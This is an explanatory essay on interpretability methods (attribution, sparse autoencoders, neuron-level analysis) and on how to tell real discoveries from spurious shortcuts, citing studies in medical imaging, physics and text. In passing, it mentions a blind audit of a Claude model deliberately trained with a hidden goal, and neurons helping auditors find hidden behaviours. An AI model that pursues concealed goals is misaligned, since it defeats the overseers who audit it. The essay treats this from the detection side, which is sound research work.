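Posner and colleagues propose to build explanation into the training, in what they call Mechanistic World Models. Such a model would contain a library of mechanisms, each consisting of a function and a list of roles for its inputs and outputs. Gravity, for instance, takes two masses and a distance and gives a force. The model could apply the same mechanism to the Earth and the Moon or to Jupiter and one of its moons by assigning different objects to the roles. Training would minimise a sum of three things:

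complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for too little reuse + prediction error over all systems

No existing model does all of this, and current benchmarks could not properly test one that did. Posner and colleagues also concede that ordinary predictive models may develop some of these properties just by getting larger.

The proposal would help with the two hospitals if training treated them as separate systems. The rule that the texture means illness would then fail at both, so training would discourage it. If the scans were pooled, though, the rule would be short and fairly accurate, and a preference for simplicity might even favour it. Neither approach would remove a confounder present at every hospital.

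The slogan is right that a feature is not automatically a fact about nature, but that doesn't mean features are useless for finding such facts. Researchers looked inside the gene and planet models and found that the models had apparently not learned the mechanisms. In the protein models, some latents did correspond to things in the world, although biologists already knew about them.

### Features as a list of things to test

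Hu and colleagues also regard a mechanism found in a model as only a source of hypotheses, but they think it can be precise enough to yield testable predictions. On this view, a model is useful if it yields hypotheses worth testing more often than guesswork does, even if it doesn't contain the truth about its subject.

The knot theorem is the best example so far. The Alzheimer's study used attribution in the same way, although its result is still uncertain.

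How well this works depends on the ranking, and attribution ranks features by how useful they are on the training data. Suppose the scans from the two hospitals also contain a real sign of disease, which appears in 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones at both. Its contribution to the log-odds is about 0.8, compared with 2.1 for the texture. A team that could test only one candidate would choose the texture, an artefact. If they could test two, they would also find the real sign. If the data contained fifty such artefacts, the team might never test the real sign, and the ranking would be worse than choosing at random.

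Attribution is therefore most useful for generating hypotheses when tests are easy to run or the data come from many sources. In the mathematics work, knots and tests were plentiful, and there were no scanners to introduce shortcuts. Medicine is much less suited to this approach because every test requires new patients.

### Who decides what is spurious?

A source tag is clearly not a sign of a horse, but other cases are harder to judge because a pattern can be spurious for one question and informative for another. An official could use the texture in the two-hospital example to estimate how many beds the hospitals need, as long as their scanners and mix of patients stay the same. The same texture is useless to a doctor deciding whether a particular patient is ill. The red hue in the skin-lesion images was probably partly spurious and partly informative.

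DeGrave and colleagues count the patient's sex as a possible shortcut even if men do have COVID-19 more often. One reason to agree is that a doctor usually knows the patient's sex already and wants the X-ray to add something new. Suppose being male doubles the odds of infection. If the network's answer already includes this and the doctor allows for it again, her estimate of the odds rises fourfold instead of twofold. In automatic screening without a doctor, using the patient's sex might improve the results.

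The main concern with race is harm. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly declared Black patients and women healthy more often than White patients and men. They write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in producing such differences, but their own experiments did not test this, because they trained networks only to predict race. Feature-level attribution could help test it if someone can first identify a race feature in the diagnostic network.

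Gichoya and colleagues doubt that such a feature can be removed, because the information seems to be spread throughout the image, and they note that critics consider removal ineffective or even harmful. They would rather have developers check a model's results separately for each group and design models for equal outcomes.

Whoever is looking at the features often has to decide whether one is a shortcut or a discovery. In the experiment with biographies, few people would dispute the researchers' judgement that a pronoun does not qualify someone for nursing. A radiologist could make the same kind of judgement about a scanner mark, but she might also reject a real sign of disease because she had never seen it before. She also can't determine from her training whether a diagnosis should be allowed to depend on a patient's race, which is a question for regulators and patients too.

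## Can the method report a pattern that is not there?

A shortcut is a real pattern in the data that the network uses, but the method can also report a pattern that the network does not use. A heatmap may highlight a tag that the network ignores, or an SAE may produce a clear latent for something the network never learned. If the hospital's texture feature were this kind of measurement error, the researchers could spend years looking for a change in lung tissue because of it.

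### People looking for an unknown shortcut

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports the main test of whether explanations help people find a shortcut that nobody has told them about. The study used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To plant a shortcut, the researchers altered the training images of one class by pasting in a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background.

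They then checked whether each classifier had learned the shortcut. For the tag, they pasted it into images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. If the classifier then assigned more than 85% of these images to the tagged class, they called it a spurious model. For a normal model, this rate had to stay below 10% for every signal and every class.

With both kinds of model available, they could measure three things about a heatmap:

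- **Known signal.** On images with the tag, they compared the spurious model's heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag.
- **Cause for concern.** On images without the tag, they compared the heatmaps of the two models. If these look alike, a person who has only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm.** On images with the tag, they again compared the heatmaps of the two models. If these look alike, a person may reject a sound model. In a variant, they compared the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

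Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Integrated gradients had these scores for the tag:

| Measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| False alarm | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
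| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The dog photographs are the most worrying case. The heatmap matched the tag almost as well when the model didn't use the tag (0.77) as when it did (0.79). Ablation would have exposed the error, because adding or removing the tag rarely changed a normal model's answer. None of the heatmap methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

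Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that heatmaps give no warning of an unknown tag. They overstate how clearly the scores support this. They count 0.35 to 0.39 as weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But two normal models might differ just as much, and someone inspecting a single model has no second one to compare it with.

They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-chosen concept affects a class. TCAV represents the concept as a direction in the network's activations, so it is the closest of their methods to attribution on internal features. It detected the tag and the stripes when these were among the chosen concepts, but it missed the blur. It raised no false alarms. When the user had not chosen the tag as a concept, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal it. A third method, which ranks training images by their influence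 on a prediction, also helped only when the researchers knew the signal.

### Two hundred participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal, while others did not. The median ratings were:

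| Participants saw | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model. Among those with a warning, only the people who saw TCAV scores did so.

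"Ineffective" is slightly too strong. Unwarned participants gave the spurious model a 3 when they saw heatmaps or TCAV scores and a 4 when they saw only predictions, a statistically significant difference. The explanations made people less sure of a bad model, but a rating of 3 means they were undecided, which falls far short of finding the tag.

### What a classifier can see in a heatmap

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations often contain the information, even if people cannot see it. They also criticised the similarity score, because its known-signal measure was still 0.965 for heatmaps of pure noise, against 1 for a perfect heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues had found scores near zero for random images, so the result evidently depends on how a team prepares the images.

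Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program:

1. Train 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without one, all to recognise simple shapes.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. Test this classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, accuracy was 72% to 83% on one set of images and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, accuracy was still at least 98% for images that didn't contain the shortcut or belong to the class the shortcut predicted. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

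This is only a partial reply, because the classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled as having the shortcut or not, while the hospital's researchers have one network and no such labels. The classifier may also have detected a side effect of the altered training data instead of the shortcut, which would explain why it succeeded on unrelated images.

None of the SAE studies described so far repeated Adebayo and colleagues' test using latents. Achtibat and colleagues told their participants which border to look for, and the researchers who used SHIFT already knew about gender. The nearest equivalent is probably a 2025 blind audit of the Claude model with the hidden goal. Three of four teams found the goal, and SAEs were among their tools. But the teams also studied the training data and the model's behaviour, so the audit does not show how well they would have done with latents alone.

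### Latents from a network that has learned nothing

An SAE can produce readable latents even from a network that was never trained. In 2025, researchers assigned random parameters to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained SAEs on them. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs from trained transformers on overall quality measures, such as how well a latent's description predicts where it will be active.

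Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists but usually keep different words apart. An SAE can then find a direction that is active only on "whale", and the description "the word whale" will perfectly predict when that direction is active. The researchers suggest that random networks largely preserve structure already in the data, or that they add some of their own.

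A version of the hospital's network with random weights would probably also respond differently to scans with and without the corner mark. An SAE trained on it might therefore contain a latent for the mark with convincing top examples, even though the network had not learned to diagnose anything.

The researchers do not dismiss SAEs. Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and attribution can add evidence that later parts of the network use them. But clear examples and a good description score are not enough to show that training produced a latent.

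The same control would be useful for the Alzheimer's study. Longer DNA fragments give Pleiades more tokens, so a version with random parameters might represent length too. If so, the model's training on human DNA would explain less of the finding. Whether fragment length is a good marker would still depend on the blood tests.

### A different dictionary each time

The latents an SAE learns depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds. For one layer of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 latents, the SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents. An older type of SAE was more consistent across seeds than the now common type that keeps a fixed number of latents active.

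A latent that appears with only one seed may still reflect a real pattern, because two SAEs can divide the same pattern differently. Suppose one SAE for the lung scans has a single texture latent with an attribution of 3 and a lesion shape latent with an attribution of 2. An SAE trained with another seed splits texture into two latents, one for texture near blood vessels and one for texture elsewhere, each with an attribution of 1.5. Lesion shape now ranks first, although the same network still uses texture just as much.

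A claim about a measurable property is therefore safer than a claim about one latent. Goodfire's team found nine latents that all correlated with fragment length. Training with a new seed might produce seven or twelve different latents, but the finding would still hold if length remained their main common property. A claim that the network has a unit for a particular texture would be much harder to defend if that unit disappeared with the next seed.

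The error term can also distort such claims. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the activations. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. An SAE's omissions are therefore partly systematic, and a larger SAE may not recover them. When researchers report that a model relies "mainly" on certain latents, they should say how much of the output the error term accounts for.

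### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Even with perfect features, an attribution score can mislead someone who expects it to answer a different question. Suppose three networks use the texture's activation a in different ways:

- Network A has a score of a.
- Network B has a score of 4a until a reaches 1, and 6 − 2a after that.
- Network C has a score of 4a until a reaches 1, and 8 − 4a after that.

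On one scan, a is 2 and the baseline is 0. Integrated gradients is complete and there is only one feature, so the feature's attribution equals the change in the score from the baseline.

| Network | Score at a = 0 | Score at a = 2 | Attribution | Score at a = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

A and B both have an attribution of 2, but slightly more texture raises the score in A and lowers it in B. A researcher who reads that attribution as "more texture means more danger" would therefore be wrong about B. In C the attribution is zero, even though a small change in texture affects the score more than it does in A or B.

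*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a general version of this. The theorems cover methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at determining how the output responds to changes near the actual input, including whether the model is sensitive to a spurious feature.

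The theorems show what can happen, but ordinary trained networks may rarely behave like B or C. Zhang and Wang found that a straight-line estimate matched the true effects almost perfectly for latents in two layers of GPT-2 Small. In all three examples, attribution also correctly gives the effect of ablating the texture, which lowers the score by 2, 2 and 0 respectively.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. To learn whether more texture means more danger, the hospital's researchers should raise the texture in small steps and record the score.

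### Unstable circuits and a dead salmon

Circuits add another source of error because the program has to select from many features and links. Méloux and colleagues tested a widely used method that scores the links with integrated gradients. When they repeated the search with a new sample of inputs, reworded prompts and different settings, the circuits varied considerably.

Redundancy could be one reason for such variation. If a network's score is min(1, a + b) and both activations are 1, a circuit with only a or only b reproduces the score. Small differences in the data can determine which one the program keeps. Each circuit passes the usual test, but neither is the sole mechanism. A researcher can at least repeat the search on many random samples and report how often each feature appears, as Goodfire's team did when it selected its 11 length measurements.

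In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues compare interpretability's problems with a neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain activity related to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and if researchers test each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will seem active by chance.

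Méloux and colleagues point out that heatmaps, probes, SAEs and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and compare it with a specific alternative. For the texture feature, one alternative is that a network with random parameters would yield an equally convincing feature.

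Such controls catch patterns that the method itself produced, but not shortcuts, because a network that has learned to use the scanner mark does differ from a random one. They also work only if the researchers randomise the right thing, which can be hard.

### A fluid model that resisted interpretation

Physics should be a good field for interpreting features, since physicists already know which quantities matter. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter network that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. Walrus was trained on 19 kinds of simulation, and they examined one of the simplest, a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into vortices.

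They trained an SAE with 22,528 latents on a layer in the middle of Walrus. To decide which latents to inspect, they used enstrophy, which measures the total amount of swirling in the fluid:

enstrophy = ∫ |ω|² dx

Here ω is the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid rotates at each point, and the integral adds up its square over the whole area. For each latent, they summed its activation over the area at every time step and calculated how closely the ranking of these sums matched that of the enstrophy values. The best latent had a rank correlation of 0.85.

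To allow for chance matches among so many latents, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and recalculated the correlations, which gave a significance threshold of 0.30. The best latent was far above the threshold, but about 10% of all latents (more than 2,000) passed it, so enstrophy did little to single out the important ones.

The shuffling may be part of the problem. Enstrophy in this flow tends to fall over time as the swirling dies down, so any latent that also fades during the simulation will have a high rank correlation with it, even if the latent has nothing to do with swirling. Shuffling the time steps destroys this shared trend, so a latent can exceed the shuffled baseline just by fading over time. A stricter control would compare simulations at the same time step and test whether the latent is more active in those with more enstrophy.

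The maps of individual latents were also hard to read. Some latents were active along one side of the boundary between two layers, and others in the middle of a layer. One latent behaved similarly in two simulations, but a latent's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next, and similar-looking vortices did not reliably activate the same latents. In simulations where the fluid looked more blurred, even the top latents showed no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found some consistency over short stretches, but no clean match with the quantities physicists use.

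Their study covers one layer, one SAE and one kind of flow, so it does not show that Walrus lacks a physical mechanism. The mechanism may be spread over several layers, or the SAE may have divided it badly. Walrus also had small but systematic errors, such as too much fine structure in the flow, so it may not have learned the physics fully. These explanations would be even harder to tell apart in biology or medicine, where nobody has a list of the right quantities.

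Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also ask whether researchers risk reading too much into features just because they are sparse or consistent. The results from the random networks suggest this risk is real.

### Do researchers need the dictionary at all?

Many of these problems come from the SAE, which researchers adopted because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped propose superposition as the explanation for this mixing, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the impression was mostly wrong. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

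Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence of superposition, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. Anyone can invent a common theme for two pictures after the fact, so a good description also has to predict how the neuron will respond to other pictures, such as these.

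Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it learns. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

For language models, he gives estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or "pole", separately:

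| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge might call separate meanings.

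He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In 2023 his project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of its neurons interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The main problem with comparing the two figures is that they come from different tools and different definitions of success. Sampling error in the newer figure is only about 4 percentage points either way. The newsletter thezvi makes a similar point about the larger jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also compares two different models.

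### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is among the sceptics. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that readable neurons guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something different in combination with others.

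This second objection is especially relevant to overlooked patterns. A network could recognise a disease from a combination of ten features that radiologists already know, and none of the ten would look new.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire and include Cammarata, supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

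They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test was easy because the inactive passages were random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would be harder to rule out than random ones, few of which mention anything similar. In a more demanding test, the team replaced neurons with simulations based on their descriptions. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons, though only for strong activations.

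*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous newcomer to the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed challenge so far. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

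The model that Tigges and colleagues used has one group of neurons that is active for every token, and they left it untouched. Including that group raises the share they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. These figures measure how many neurons matter, not whether each has one meaning, so they do not directly contradict the 90% estimate, but they do show how much a person might still have to read.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, from Anthropic's fellows programme) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, though the inputs alone make it seem polysemantic. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts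 at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure does not measure how often a neuron has different meanings on different occasions.

### What readable neurons would change

If Cammarata is right, researchers could use the same formula to calculate attributions for neurons directly. They would not have to train an SAE, choose its size or worry that a different seed would have produced different features. A neuron is part of the model, so it has no reconstruction error. Researchers would still have to account for attention, which is not made of these neurons.

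In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Marks and colleagues were much less successful at removing gender from their classifier when they used neurons instead of latents. But they used a very small model, and Cammarata argues that neurons become narrower as models grow, so the comparison would be worth repeating on a large model.

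If the V-shape neuron does detect V shapes, people misread it for years because they described it with nouns such as "cat" and "car". A feature that seems to mix unrelated things may therefore be one of the better places to look for an overlooked pattern, since those things could share a property that people have no word for. The feature could also be a plain mixture, so a researcher would need to predict its response to new inputs before believing in the pattern.

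So far, most of the evidence for single meanings comes from Goodfire. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

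## What tests separate a discovery from a shortcut?

Attribution produces a list of candidates, whether the units are neurons or SAE latents. A candidate can be wrong in several ways, and each test excludes only some of them. It makes sense to start with the tests that need nothing but a computer, and to leave those that need new patients or a laboratory until last:

| Test | Error it excludes | What it requires |
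|---|---|---|
| Ablate and steer the feature | The model does not use it | The model |
| Repeat the search with random models, shuffled labels and new seeds | The tool produced it | Retraining |
| Build a simple classifier on the named pattern | The name is wrong | A way to measure the pattern without the model |
| Compare within hospitals or batches, and on data collected in another way | A confounder produced it | More data, with records of their origin |
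| Run an experiment or prove a theorem | The pattern does not hold in the world, or holds for another reason | A laboratory or a mathematician |

### From the model to the world

Ablation and steering would show the hospital's researchers that their network uses the texture, and that more texture pushes the answer towards "malignant". They would then need to know how many equally convincing candidates the search produces when there is nothing to find. They could shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, retrain the network and repeat the whole search. If the search returns 12 latents with the true diagnoses and an average of 9 with shuffled ones, most of the 12 could be noise. Random networks and new SAE seeds are similar checks on the latents themselves.

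In the two-hospital example, the test exposes the shortcut only if the researchers shuffle diagnoses within each hospital. Shuffling them across both hospitals breaks the link between texture and illness, so the texture predicts the true diagnoses better than the shuffled ones and looks like a discovery. If the researchers shuffle only within each hospital, hospital A still has most of the illness and most of the texture, and the texture contributes about as much to the prediction as before. Because it predicts shuffled diagnoses about as well as true ones, it doesn't help a doctor diagnose an individual patient.

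The name given to a latent that passes these checks is still a guess. If researchers call the texture "fine streaks", they can test the name by writing a program that counts streaks in the pixels and using a logistic regression to predict the diagnosis from that count. If the latent predicts the diagnosis well but the count doesn't predict it at all, the name is wrong or incomplete. If the count does predict it, the researchers can use this measurable quantity in place of the latent, as Goodfire's team did when it replaced nine latents with fragment lengths.

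Comparing patients within one hospital removes differences that exist only between hospitals, but not differences inside the hospital, such as staff using a portable scanner for the sickest patients. Data that another group collected differently offer better protection, such as scans from a screening programme that uses the same machine for everyone.

Even a pattern that holds everywhere may not be a cause. Posner and colleagues mention the falling barometer, which accompanies an approaching storm but does not explain it. A doctor can diagnose from a reliable sign without knowing what produces it. But the cause matters a great deal for treatment, so researchers there have to intervene, as the biologists did when they edited the Sox2 motif.

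A pattern that passes the later tests does not need the earlier ones, as the knot theorem shows. Ablation and shuffled labels mainly save researchers from spending money on unpromising candidates.

### What a second cohort is worth

The kind of new data matters more than the amount, as a hypothetical screening shows. Suppose that of 1,000 candidate patterns, 50 are real, 100 are tied to a confounder and 850 have no connection with the disease. A statistical test detects 80% of true associations and wrongly accepts 5% of the unconnected patterns. The patterns tied to the confounder are true associations in these data, so the test detects 80% of them too.

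| Stage | Real | Tied to a confounder | Empty | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50 | 100 | 850 | 5% |
| After one test | 40 | 80 | 42.5 | 25% |
| After a second cohort with the same confounder | 32 | 64 | 2.1 | 33% |
| After a second cohort without it | 32 | 4 | 2.1 | 84% |

Testing on a second cohort removes nearly all the empty patterns, whether or not that cohort has the same confounder as the first. When it does, the patterns tied to the confounder pass as easily as the real ones. Otherwise only 5% of those 80 patterns pass, which is no better than the empty patterns.

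More cohorts of the same kind would not help. Confounded patterns start out twice as common as real ones, and testing on another such cohort removes the same fraction of both, so the share of real patterns can never rise above a third. A stricter significance threshold has the same limit. But a third cohort that is also free of the confounder would raise the share from 84% to 99%.

Actual cohorts usually fall in between. If half of the confounded patterns recur in the second cohort, 47% of the patterns that pass both tests are real. The tests also reject 18 of the 50 real patterns, which fail one or the other.

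### Sex in photographs of the eye

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, something ophthalmologists do not learn to do. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used this task to test a procedure for turning what a network has learned into something doctors can use. The task itself has little clinical use, but they chose it because most medical image collections record the patient's sex.

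They treated pictures of the network's decisions as inspiration and not as evidence. The procedure had four steps:

1. Develop a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, from a public collection and a hospital in Vancouver.
2. Study visualisations of its decisions, and write down measurable differences between men and women that they suggest.
3. Measure each of these differences on 100 photographs that had no part in step 1.
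4. Measure the significant ones again on 400 further photographs, with a correction for the number of tests.

The team wrote down 14 hypotheses about the vessels and the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Nine showed a significant difference on the 100 photographs, and five of those were also significant on the other 400. In men, the vessels were longer in total, had more nodes and branches, and covered more of the upper temple-side quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

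Nine of the 14 hypotheses passed the first test. If all 14 had been false, a 5% threshold would have let through fewer than one on average, so chance is not a good explanation for these results. But four of the nine failed the second test, on a set four times as large, so a team that had stopped after the first would have reported differences it could not repeat. The correction made the second test stricter, which may account for some of the failures.

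The five confirmed differences may amount to only two findings. A vessel network with a greater total length will usually also have more branches and nodes, so four of the five probably describe much the same thing.

The study dealt with some confounders. The team left out diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on illnesses more common in one sex, and the men and women in the test photographs did not differ significantly in age, but the datasets did not include ethnicity. All 500 test photographs also came from the Vancouver hospital that had supplied a third of the development images. If something about that hospital's patients or cameras differed between men and women, both tests would have confirmed that difference.

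Eye size is another possible explanation. Men's eyes are slightly longer on average, and a camera with a fixed angle of view captures more of the retina in a longer eye. Photographs of men's eyes could therefore show more vessels even if those vessels do not branch more. The difference would still help predict sex, but it would come from eye size. Comparing men and women with eyes of equal length would test this explanation. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* examines how a related index, calculated from measurements on retinal photographs, correlates with body height and eye length.

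Testing on photographs from elsewhere would also be informative, because networks for this task lose accuracy on them. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports 86.5% accuracy on images from the training source and 78.6% on images from another centre. In a later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari's group matched its patients more closely, choosing 2,967 photographs so that men and women were similar in age, ethnicity and disease severity.

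In the 2023 study, the team then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards they improved by a very large margin (2.63 standard deviations). They learned named features that anyone can measure, unlike the chess grandmasters, who had to learn from examples that nobody could fully explain.

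### Hypotheses about texts

HypotheSAEs applies a similar division of labour to text. Its inventors, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start from texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and the number of clicks they received:

1. Convert each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers with an existing language model, and train an SAE on these embeddings.
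2. Predict the outcome from the latents with a regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero, and keep the latents that remain.
3. Show a language model texts that activate a latent strongly and weakly, and ask for a concept that is present in the first group and absent from the second.

Each concept becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. In a regression on latents, weight times activation is an exact attribution, so step 2 needs no gradients. The method looks for patterns in the texts and uses the latents to describe them. It does not explain an existing classifier, because the language model behind the embeddings never learned to predict clicks.

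To test the hypotheses without the latents, the team had a second language model read texts that the search had not used and mark whether each concept was present. A new regression then tested whether these marks predicted the outcome.

Movva and colleagues also prove how much a bad name can cost. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

separation of the concept ≥ separation of the latent − mismatch

- Separation is the difference between the average outcome with the latent or concept and the average outcome without it.
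- Mismatch is (1 − m) / q.
- m is the smaller of precision (how often the latent is active when the concept is present) and recall (how often the concept is present when the latent is active).
- q is the share of texts without the latent or the share without the concept, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a latent is active on 10% of headlines. Those headlines win 68% of their comparisons with a rival headline, and the others win 48%, so the latent's separation is 0.20. If the named concept is also present in 10% of headlines and m is 0.9, the mismatch is 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, so the concept's separation must be at least 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09. If m is 0.8, the mismatch is 0.22, which is larger than the latent's separation, so the formula gives no positive lower bound for the concept.

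In an appendix, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an experiment on the names given to 20 latents from restaurant reviews. It generated ten names for each latent and compared the best with the worst. The better name predicted ratings better for 17 of the 20. For one latent, the name "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation in ratings. A vaguer name for the same latent, about the restaurant attempting to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3% and was not significant.

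The main comparison covered headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp and speeches from the United States Congress of 2005 to 2007. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. BERTopic groups texts into topics, NLParam names the neurons of a small network trained on the outcome, and HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses directly. The table shows how many were significant on the held-out texts, after correction for 20 tests:

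| Dataset | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Reviews | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Speeches | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Total out of 60 | 45 | 23 | 24 | 20 |

The regression tested all 20 hypotheses together, so a method that proposed the same idea several times got less credit. A hypothesis can also be predictive without being informative. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly repeats the rating.

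The team also tested HypotheSAEs on data with known answers, where the outcome was whether an article or a bill belonged to one of several topics. HypotheSAEs recovered these topics best on most measures. The abstract claims an advantage of at least 0.06 on the main score, but that is roughly the average over three tests, and on the bills the advantage over BERTopic was only 0.02.

### What held-out texts cannot exclude

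Held-out speeches come from the same Congress as the training speeches, so they have the same confounders. For example, one concept the SAE learned was "North Dakota or its communities". Both of that state's senators were Democrats at the time, and both are Republicans now. Mentions of North Dakota could therefore predict a Democratic speaker in any number of held-out speeches from 2005 to 2007 but predict the wrong party today.

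Researchers who already suspect a confounder can account for it when they select latents. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs by choosing latents with a model that includes such factors. If the model includes the speaker's state, for example, mentions of North Dakota should add little. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) instead uses latents to describe the confounders in a text, so that a study of some other cause can adjust for them.

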